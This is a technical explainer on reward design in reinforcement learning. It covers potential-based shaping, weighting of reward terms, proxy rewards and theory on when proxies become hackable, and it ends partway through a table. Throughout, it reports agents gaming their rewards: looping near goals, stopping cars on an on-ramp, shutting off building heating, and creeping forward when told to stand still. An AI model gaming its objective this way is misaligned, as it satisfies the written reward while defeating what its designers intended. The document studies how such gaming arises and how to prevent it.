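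The baseline reward gave up to 10 per step for matching a commanded velocity and up to 5 for matching a commanded turning rate. It subtracted small amounts for effort and jerky movement, and 100 for failures such as tipping over. The second design added direct shaping for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. The third used the same three quantities as potentials. Jeon and colleagues tuned the weights by hand, trained each design ten times, and compared them using only the baseline reward.

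All three designs reached similar performance, though potential-based shaping earned slightly more and learned slightly faster. Its variance across ten runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. That suggests more consistent training, but ten runs are too few to be sure. If the results are normally distributed, one variance would have to be about four times the other to pass a standard test at the 5% level, but here the ratio is only about two.

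The differences in movement were clearer. The baseline robots ran with their legs turned inwards and often failed in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this gait gave the robots sideways stability and helped them avoid falls early in training, then persisted. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. With direct shaping, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.6 that the reward specified, compared with 0.639 metres when the same height term was used as a potential. This is what the theory predicts, since direct shaping rewards the robot for every step it spends at the target height, while a potential rewards it only for getting there.

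They then varied the weight of one shaping term at a time from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance on the baseline reward changed far less with potential-based terms than with direct ones. A large direct reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The main benefit they found was easier tuning, which matters because designers spend much of their time adjusting the weights of ordinary reward terms.

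Jeon and colleagues found that the discount in their potential-based shaping term could make learning unstable, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 in PPO. They acknowledge that this "technically" gives up policy invariance. The instability probably arose because the discounted term can penalise progress. If the robot improves a potential from 0.900 to 0.905, the shaping reward is $0.99\times0.905-0.900 = -0.004$. At 100 control steps per second, most improvements are that small.

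Simple algebra shows how much the change affects the objective:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big) + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

Dropping the discount is the same as keeping the safe term and adding 1% of the potential as direct shaping. At the tuned weights, the three potentials add up to at most 6, so the unsafe part is worth at most 0.06 per step. The direct design could give up to 11 per step, compared with the 15 available for following the commands. Even if a fallen robot kept its final potential, it would keep at most 6, while the penalty for falling is 100. The humanoid therefore trained on almost the original objective, and its robustness to the weights is good evidence for the theory even though the guarantee no longer strictly held. The study covers only one simulated robot, so it is unknown whether this robustness extends to others.

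### Lava, walls and unexplained loops

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the gap between the theorem and training more directly, using 9 × 9 grid worlds with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one task a wall with a single opening crossed the map, and in the other a line of lava did. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal gave a reward just under 1, depending on the number of steps, and each episode was limited to 324 steps. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area of the grid.

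The experiments used PPO from Stable-Baselines3 with VecNormalize, in 160 runs of three million steps, with ten seeds for each setting. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest safe path. Both were scaled to −1 at the start and set to zero at the goal and in the lava. As a control, some agents, like the bicycle agent, received a bonus for getting closer to the goal in a straight line and lost nothing for moving away. The table gives the results for the lava task with the larger view. Learning speed is the area under the success-rate curve, with a maximum of 1. Early deaths are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

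| | Learning speed | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 | 0.225 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 | 0.533 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 | 0.289 |
| Bonus for approach only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.077 |

None of the 20 agents with the approach bonus learned either task, and nearly all their episodes ended in loops. The objective was at fault, because looping could earn more than finishing. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. At that rate, an agent one square from the goal would earn about 1.9 by going back and forth forever, but only about 1.1 by finishing. Most of the agents with the straight-line potential learned, although they had the same information about distance.

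The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task because the unshaped agents had trouble finding the opening. After early training, those agents rarely died. In 88% of the episodes that timed out, they never crossed the lava line. The evidence that this potential beats no shaping is borderline with the larger view ($p = 0.0499$) and stronger with the smaller one ($p = 0.007$). The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit over no shaping. In the wall task with the larger view, plain PPO already learned well, so neither potential could improve it much.

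The early deaths are partly a side effect of the rule for final states. Because the potential is zero in lava and negative everywhere else, stepping into lava gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for a step into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping total is 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. But dying gives a large immediate reward, and early in training the critic hasn't yet learned how much later reward the agent loses by dying.

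The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because it also applies to the shortest-path potential, which raised early deaths only from 0.225 to 0.289 with the larger view. The straight-line potential also rewards moving towards the goal when lava is in the way, which probably explains much of the difference. With the smaller view, early deaths were 0.187 without shaping, 0.430 with the shortest-path potential and 0.582 with the straight-line potential. Lowering the potential of squares next to lava did not help. The agent loses 0.118 when it enters such a square, but gets it back by stepping into the lava.

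Some agents with the shortest-path potential failed, and nobody has explained why. In the wall task with the smaller view, three of ten runs with this potential never learned the task, and the agents went round in loops until time ran out. All ten agents without shaping learned it. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal, about 2.5 to 2.8 compared with 2.1. The small reward the agent earns on every step, even when it makes no progress, therefore seemed a likely cause.

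To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except in final states, so that standing still gave the agent a small negative shaping reward instead of a small positive one. Two of ten runs still failed, and the agents looped about as often as before. The shift also makes the final step into the goal lose about 0.9 in shaping reward, which nearly cancels the task reward on that step, and several of the other runs learned slowly.

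The remaining possible causes are a critic that cannot learn $V-\Phi$ from such a small view and the scale of the shaping rewards after normalisation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither. The failures may also be partly due to chance, since the shortest-path potential did not differ significantly from no shaping in this setting ($p = 0.22$).

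## How do the weights of reward terms turn into unwanted behaviour?

A designer can give a potential-based shaping term any weight without changing the best policy. Most terms in a robot's reward have no such protection. They reward speed, balance or smooth movement directly, and the designer adds them up with hand-picked weights:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Multiplying one reward term's weight by 10 changes how much the agent should give up on the other terms to gain more on that one, so a different policy may earn the highest return. Multiplying every weight by 10 doesn't change which policy earns the most, because it rescales the whole reward.

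*Bridging the Gap*, which adapts SAC to legged robots, lists typical weights. Three Unitree quadrupeds receive up to 1.5 per step for matching a commanded velocity and up to 0.75 for matching a commanded turning rate. They are penalised by 2.0 times their squared vertical speed and 0.0002 times the sum of their squared joint torques. For the G1, a Unitree humanoid, the two tracking weights are 1.0 and 2.0, so turning counts four times as much relative to velocity as it does for the quadrupeds.

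A weight is a poor measure of its term's importance, because the terms have different units. If each of a four-legged robot's twelve motors exerts 10 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 1,200 and reduce the reward by 0.24 per step. Bouncing at 0.1 metres per second reduces it by 0.02. The torque penalty is twelve times as large in this example, although its weight is 10,000 times smaller.

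### The weight at which a robot stops running

Suppose a robot receives 1 per step for staying upright, plus its speed $v$, minus a weight $w$ times its effort $e$:

$$r = 1 + v - w\,e$$

It can stand, walk or run, and for now it never falls. The table gives its reward per step at four effort weights.

| | Speed | Effort | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 1.5$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
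| Walking | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Running | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Running earns more than standing as long as $1 + 3 - 2w$ exceeds 1, so the best policy switches from running to standing at $w = 1.5$. At $w = 1.49$ the robot should run at full speed, and at $w = 1.51$ it should not move. This jump in behaviour is hard to detect from the reward, because the best policy earns 1.02 per step at the first weight and 1.00 at the second.

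Walking is never the best policy in this example. It takes half the effort of running but covers only a third of the distance, so whenever the effort weight is low enough to make walking worthwhile, running is better still. A designer who wants the robot to walk therefore has to change the reward terms, not just the effort weight, for example by rewarding the robot for matching a commanded speed of 1 metre per second.

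The survival bonus adds 1 to every row, so it affects the comparison only when one way of moving is riskier than another. Suppose the running robot has a 1% chance of falling on each step, which ends the episode, while the standing robot never falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth about 50 to the running robot and 100 to the standing one. Standing still then becomes the best policy at an effort weight of about 1.0 instead of 1.5. If the designer raises the survival bonus from 1 to 3 to discourage falls, this happens at about 0.015. Raising the bonus can therefore make the robot stand still even if the effort weight is unchanged and was previously harmless.

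An agent can also get stuck standing still during training even when the effort weight is low enough that running is the best policy, much as a constant penalty per step can keep a Hopper from learning to hop. For example, running is best up to a weight of 1.5, but an agent that staggers along at 0.3 metres per second with an effort of 1 would get more reward by standing still if the weight is above 0.3. With Ant's effort weight of 0.5, walking at 1 metre per second gets more reward than standing still only if the squared torques add up to less than 2.

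### Turning off the heating

Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, ran into this kind of switch in a simulation of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Their agents control equipment such as fans and dampers, and receive the reward

$$r = -\,\overline{(T - T_{\text{target}})^2} - w_E\,\frac{E}{E_{\text{base}}}$$

The first term is the squared temperature error in degrees Celsius, averaged over the building's zones. In the second term, $E$ is the energy used in the current step, and $E_{\text{base}}$ is the average energy that a conventional controller uses per step in the same type of building and climate. VecNormalize divides the whole reward, but Taboga and colleagues divide only the energy term, by a constant, so that one weight would express the same trade-off between comfort and energy in thousands of different buildings.

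PPO agents were trained in a small and a medium office with weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 on the energy term of the reward. Higher weights reduced energy use, as intended. Temperature errors hardly changed in the medium office, but in the small office the agent turned the system off at high weights.

A rough calculation shows why turning everything off can be the best policy. An agent that holds the temperature perfectly, using as much energy as the conventional controller, loses $w_E$ per step, while one that turns everything off loses the square of the temperature drift. Turning everything off is therefore better if the typical drift is less than $\sqrt{w_E}$, which is 0.7 degrees at a weight of 0.5 and 2.2 degrees at a weight of 5. Dividing by $E_{\text{base}}$ gives the energy term a similar size in every building, but it doesn't equalise how far the temperature drifts when the heating stops,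 so the same weight can make turning everything off the better policy in one building but not in another.

The experiment does not show whether turning the system off was optimal in the small office or only an easy policy to learn. Taboga and colleagues conclude that equal weights do not guarantee equal trade-offs, even after normalisation. They chose a weight of 0.5 by looking at the agents' behaviour, because it produced no degenerate policies in a small set of test buildings, in winter or in summer.

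### A humanoid that crept forward

The shape of a term can matter more than its weight. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used PPO to train a simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall, to follow speed commands. For a command $c$ and an actual speed $v$, the robot received

$$e^{-(c-v)^2/\sigma^2}$$

with $\sigma$ at 0.5 metres per second. *Bridging the Gap* uses the same bell-shaped curve with the same width. Whenever the command was zero, Bora's robot crept forward instead of standing still.

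The curve is nearly flat at its peak, so a robot that drifts at 0.2 metres per second still receives 0.85 out of a possible 1. Let $g(v)$ stand for everything else that drifting does to the return. Stepping slightly forward may make balancing easier, for example. With a command of zero, the total is

$$f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v), \qquad f'(v) = -\frac{2v}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g'(v)$$

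At $v = 0$ the first part of the slope is zero, so $f'(0) = g'(0)$. If drifting forward brings any advantage proportional to speed, however slight, the robot earns more by drifting a little than by standing still. Suppose each metre per second of drift adds 0.5 to the reward. At 0.05 metres per second, the robot gains 0.025 from drifting and loses only 0.010 from the bell curve. The best drift is about 0.06 metres per second. Doubling the weight on the bell curve would halve this drift but not eliminate it, because the bell curve's slope at zero would still be zero.

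Bora fixed the problem by subtracting $\lambda |v|$ from the reward whenever the command was zero. This penalty has a slope of $\lambda$ even at speeds close to zero, so standing still becomes a local maximum once $\lambda$ exceeds $g'(0)$. With $\lambda$ at 1.5, the measured drift was between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

A second fault came from a missing term, which is equivalent to a weight of zero. Bora's settings for rough terrain left out the penalty on twisting the waist because they came from a robot that turns at the hips. The trained humanoid kept its waist twisted to the joint's 45-degree limit on every step. When no term directly depends on an angle, the best angle is determined by its small side effects on the rest of the reward. If more twist always increases the reward slightly, the agent learns to twist as far as the joint allows.

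A quadratic penalty of $\mu q^2$ on the waist angle $q$ has a slope of about $1.6\mu$ at the limit, with the angle in radians. If this exceeded the slope of those side effects, the best angle would move back inside the range, so even a small weight can be enough when the side effects are small. Bora eventually replaced the penalty with a commanded waist angle, which the policy observes and is rewarded for matching. The average error was then below 4 degrees in all four stages of training.

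The twisted waist didn't show up in the training logs, where the twisted robot looked better than the corrected one. It averaged a reward of 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected robot, and fell in 2.8% of cases rather than 5.3%. The change in the reward formula may explain part of the difference in reward, but it can't explain the difference in falls.

Bora's paper, which also covers faults in training schedules and evaluation, has one author and uses one simulated robot, one sequence of training stages and one random seed. The derivations don't depend on this setup, but the measured effect sizes might differ on another robot or in another run.

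### Wrong weights and wrong quantities

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of how such faults affect more and less capable agents. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they defined a true reward, representing the intended objective, and trained agents on altered versions of it, called proxy rewards. They sorted the nine proxy rewards into three kinds.

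| Kind of error | Example | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best-known case is a highway with an on-ramp. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy replaced commuting time with the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 15 metres per second, the average speed is 15. If it stays on the ramp while the others drive at 20, the average is about 18. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy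 reward, even though the waiting car never completes its commute.

As the networks grow, the proxy reward rises, but the true reward suddenly drops and the agent behaves in a qualitatively different way. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. In the COVID task, the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but would have been unpopular.

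In these tests, wrong weights did less damage than wrong quantities, causing harm in one case out of four. The running robot suggests why. If the designer's priorities imply an effort weight of 1.2 but the reward uses 0.5, the mistake is harmless because running is best at both weights. If they imply a weight of 3, the same reward is harmful, and more so for a more capable agent. An agent that only manages to walk earns 1.5 per step under the written reward and −1 under the intended one, while an agent that learns to run earns 3 and −2. A wrong weight therefore matters when a switching point lies between it and the right one, and the damage may appear only once the agent is capable enough to find the policy that the wrong weight favours.

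Nine proxies are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer. The categories also overlap, since leaving out the political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Network size is only one measure of capability. In Riverraid, a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement did no harm as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that proxy for longer, the true reward first rose along with the proxy reward and then fell.

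Later researchers kept these tasks as test cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same blocked on-ramp, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) again uses the traffic and pandemic simulations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that the proxies look sensible under ordinary behaviour. For example, when cars drive much as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Training on the proxy then leads the agent to situations where this relationship no longer holds. Laidlaw and colleagues penalised agents for visiting situations that a reasonable starting policy seldom visits. This improved the true reward in every environment they tested, including the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, without changing the proxy's weights.

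### Tuning by trial and error

Designers mostly find weights by trying them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A designer who works this way keeps the weights that do well with one algorithm and one set of hyperparameters. Booth and colleagues asked whether those weights would also do well with other algorithms and hyperparameters.

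Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such reward functions, with ten runs each, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the actual task. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

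The two rankings had little in common. Their correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.11 when the learning rate changed and 0.07 when the discount factor was lowered from 0.99 to 0.8. With one of the rewards, agents were fed for at most about 10 steps per episode on average at the higher discount factor, but for more than 40 at the lower one.

The discount factor is part of the objective, so changing it can change which policy is best for a given reward. Changing the learning rate leaves the objective the same, so the reshuffling it produced came from the learning process and partly from random variation between runs. A comparison of 107 rewards written by people found similar reshuffling across algorithms. The correlation was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, a simpler related algorithm, and −0.04 between PPO and DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

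Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, work on this task for an hour. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. In 53% of cases, the best policy for the final reward failed to do the task in at least some layouts of the grid. The most common cause was that participants set each state's reward by how good the state seemed, without adding up what the agent would collect over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which seemed a reasonable middle value but made staying at the water and drinking forever the best policy.

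Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if their final reward did worse than one of their own earlier attempts under at least one of three standard algorithms. The required margin was only four steps out of 200 per episode, so some cases were mild, but others were severe. One participant's final reward kept a DDQN agent fed for about 0.2 steps per episode, while a reward they had discarded kept it fed for 28.

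This evidence comes from a single grid world, and nobody knows whether rankings are as unstable for robots. If they are, comparisons between algorithms are hard to trust. An algorithm may do better on a benchmark only because somebody tuned the benchmark's reward with a similar algorithm.

Language models now do some of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a language model writes reward code, an agent trains on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted their weights. The paper suggests this is why further rounds brought less and less improvement.

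The same paper found faults in rewards that people had written. On the walking and crawling tasks in a humanoid benchmark, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the paper's authors rated videos of them and judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote controllers by hand that earned similar scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The benchmark's reward evidently puts little weight on which way the robot faces, much as Bora's reward put none on the waist. In another benchmark, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

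### What hand-tuned weights achieve

Despite these faults, many working robots were trained with weighted sums of hand-tuned reward terms. Bora, who is critical of the method, notes that reinforcement learning now produces walking and whole-body controllers that run on real machines, and that most of their training pipelines use such sums. But published weights are the ones kept after tuning, so they reveal little about how many others failed first.

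Controlled comparisons show that adding well-chosen reward terms can greatly raise an agent's success rate, but that the same approach can also lower it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, an agent in a grid world had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 2.3% of episodes when it was rewarded only for reaching the goal, and in 100% with hand-tuned bonuses for intermediate steps. One reward written by a language model for the same task gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent trained with it walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. On a different task, crossing four rooms, hand-tuned bonuses lowered the success rate from 27% to 18%.

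Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, describe how laborious the tuning is for walking humanoids. Testing a single value of one coefficient takes hours to days of training, even with many simulations in parallel, and its effect is hard to predict. A robot may save energy by walking unsteadily, or walk steadily by wasting energy. They therefore took energy out of the reward and set a limit on it instead. If $J^R$ is the return from the remaining reward terms, $J^E$ the discounted energy use and $b$ the limit, their method looks for the policy that maximises

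$$J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^E(\pi) - b\big)$$

and raises $\lambda$ when the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it when the robot stays below. The multiplier $\lambda$ is still a weight on energy, but the algorithm sets it, just as SAC tunes its temperature to reach a target entropy. The designer chooses $b$, which has a physical meaning, and lowers it step by step. Speed tracking and stability remain in the reward.

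On BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, the method used about 2.3 times less energy than PPO with a weighted energy penalty, and about 6 times less than model predictive control, a standard technique that plans movements with a physical model of the robot. These ratios are also evidence in favour of hand-tuned weights, since they imply that the PPO controller used less than half as much energy as model predictive control.

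A designer who sets a limit still has to consider which behaviour it favours. If the robot in the earlier example may use an average effort of at most 1, it can still move faster on average by running half the time and standing still for the other half than by walking. This averages 1.5 metres per second, for the same effort as walking at 1 metre per second. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constraints in general require the designer to specify the right limits instead of the right reward.

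## When does a changed reward become a proxy that can be gamed?

A library that clips a penalty and a designer who adds a bonus both replace one reward with another. The new reward is a proxy for the old one, and an agent may find ways to raise the first that lower the second. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise condition for when this is possible. Two rewards, with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$, are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

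$$J_1(\pi') > J_1(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi') < J_2(\pi)$$

Skalse and colleagues don't require either policy to be optimal, because training often stops at a policy far from the best, and nobody can predict which one. They mention an agent on HalfCheetah that learned to turn cartwheels and beat all earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

### A cleaning robot and a theorem

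Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true reward is the number of rooms cleaned. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean each room or leave it, it has eight policies, and no switch between them raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

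The first proxy also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with probability 0.5. Raising the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. The same changes have the same effect from any starting probabilities that leave room for them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable over such a set, they must rank all its policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current step, but it assumes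 nothing more about how the environment responds to actions.

The proof relies on the return being a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If two rewards weigh these visits differently in a way that affects the ranking, some small change in the visits raises one sum and lowers the other. A set that contains every small adjustment contains that change too.

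The problem remains if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within a small margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets still contains an open set. Over a finite set of policies, however, a proxy can be unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem for this case by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The finite case is of little help with PPO and SAC, which train stochastic policies. The main theorem doesn't strictly cover continuous torques, but it would cover a simulation that rounded states and torques to a fine grid.

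A hackable pair of proxy and true rewards does not always lead to gaming. The definition is symmetric, so a pair can also count as hackable because of policies with a low proxy return and a high true return. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find such policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They say their definition is arguably too strict.

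### Which changes alter the ranking

The same condition applies to the changes that libraries and designers make, with the task reward as one reward and the training reward as the other. Two rewards rank all policies identically if they differ only by a positive factor, by potential-based shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) call this last change S′-redistribution.

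In the finite tasks the theorem covers, no other changes preserve a ranking in which some policies are better than others. The discounted visits to each state must equal its starting probability plus the discounted visits that lead into it. Potential-based shaping has one free number for each of these equations, so it can produce every reward change that adds the same amount to all policies' returns.

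| Change to the reward | Can the ranking of policies change? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | No | The agent maximises reward alone |
| Positive scaling with an entropy bonus | Yes | The temperature is fixed; a fixed entropy target removes the effect once the temperature has settled |
| Running normalisation | Hardly, for PPO without an entropy bonus | The divisor would have to change noticeably within an episode; a fixed temperature makes any change in it matter |
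| Clipping | Yes | Some reward the agent can reach exceeds the limit |
| Constant offset | Yes | The agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts |
| Potential-based shaping | No | The discount matches the agent's, and the potential is zero where an episode ends |
| Direct shaping | Yes | The bonus does not happen to have the potential-based form |
| Reweighting | Yes | The weights change by different factors, and policies can trade one term against another |

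The entropy bonus needs a slightly wider definition because it depends on the policy as well as the state and action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a value inversion as the same pair of inequalities for any two ways of valuing policies. Zhang and colleagues' two-step task contains such an inversion, since multiplying every reward by more than 1.15 reverses the order of its good and bad states.

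A reward change can alter how policies rank without changing which one is best. In the earlier example of a robot that can stand, walk or run, running is best at effort weights of both 0.5 and 1.2, but walking beats standing only at 0.5. If the designer's priorities imply a weight of 1.2 and the written reward uses 0.5, the two rewards form a hackable pair, because an agent that progresses from standing to walking improves on the written reward but does worse by the designer's standard. If it then learns to run, it does better on both.

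### Why optimising a proxy helps at first

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls as an agent trains on a proxy. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts, and these points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and training on it moves the policy roughly along the path of steepest ascent.

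In a simplified, two-dimensional version, suppose a robot spends a share $x$ of its time on the kitchen and a share $y$ on the attic, and is idle for the rest. The true reward is $x + 2y$, but the proxy swaps the weights, giving $2x + y$.

| | Kitchen | Attic | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

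While the robot has idle time, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to add two minutes in the kitchen for every minute in the attic, which also raises the true reward. Once the idle time runs out, the robot can raise the proxy further only by moving time from the attic to the kitchen, which lowers the true reward by as much as it raises the proxy.

The angle between the two rewards here is about 37 degrees. If it were below about 18 degrees, the true reward would have risen all the way. In more dimensions, the path meets one face after another and changes direction at each one, so the true reward has more chances to fall as optimisation continues.

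Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised more strongly, using grid worlds, branching trees and randomly generated tasks with up to 512 states. For each run they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending it with the other. They found the policies by value iteration, which computes them directly from the task's rules, so slow learning or poor exploration could not have caused a drop. They varied how strongly the proxy was optimised, for example by changing the temperature of an entropy bonus. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 data points. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence about rewards that people write. Pan and colleagues tested nine hand-made proxies, and five did harm as networks grew.

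They define optimisation pressure as $e^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature, so a temperature of 1 gives a pressure of 0.37. Making rewards ten times as large lowers the effective temperature to 0.1 and raises the pressure to 0.90. At a fixed temperature, a larger reward scale can therefore push an agent past the point where the proxy stops helping, even though the proxy still ranks policies in the same order.

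**A rule for stopping early.** If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, Karwowski and colleagues can say when to stop. Training should end once the proxy return rises by less than

$$\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

per unit of distance travelled in the space of visit counts. Here $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, leaving out any part that cannot affect the ranking. In the two-dimensional example, this threshold is $0.6 \times 2.24 = 1.34$. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit while the robot has idle time and by 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the best point on the path, where the true reward is 1.33.

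The rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, so it can sacrifice a lot of reward. If the proxy in the example had been right, stopping there would have given up 0.33 of a possible 2, or 17%. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It also requires an upper bound on the angle and an estimate of the visit counts, which are hard to obtain for a simulated robot. If the true angle is larger than the bound, the guarantee no longer holds.

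### Correlation under a base policy

Nearly every proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, so it does not separate sensible proxies from absurd ones. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in the traffic task. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

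This rules out cases such as training on the negative of the true reward, which does harm but was never a plausible proxy. It also rules out mediocre policies that still beat the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* connects the two definitions by showing that a repaired reward is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense when only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward are compared.

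Correlation ignores reward scale. To compute it, one subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so multiplying the proxy by 100 or adding 5 to it leaves $r$ unchanged. The method that Laidlaw and colleagues derive from their definition does involve the scale. It maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

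where $\tilde R$ is the proxy, $J$ is its average reward per step with later steps discounted, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation under the base policy. The $\chi^2$ term measures how far the policy's visits $\mu_\pi$ differ from the base policy's, and it grows very quickly for states the base policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any policy that scores higher than the base policy on this objective also earns more true reward, provided it never goes where the base policy never goes.

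If every reward is multiplied by $c$ while $\lambda$ stays the same, the objective becomes

$$c\,\Big(J(\pi,\tilde R) - \frac{\lambda}{c}\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big)$$

so the penalty for leaving the base policy is in effect $c$ times weaker. The temperature in SAC behaves in the same way. The table gives a made-up example with $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, so that $\lambda$ should be 0.6. One policy improves modestly on the base policy, and the other exploits the proxy in states that the base policy hardly ever visits.

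| | Proxy gain per step | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Objective at $\lambda = 0.6$ | Rewards × 10, $\lambda = 0.6$ | Rewards × 10, $\lambda = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
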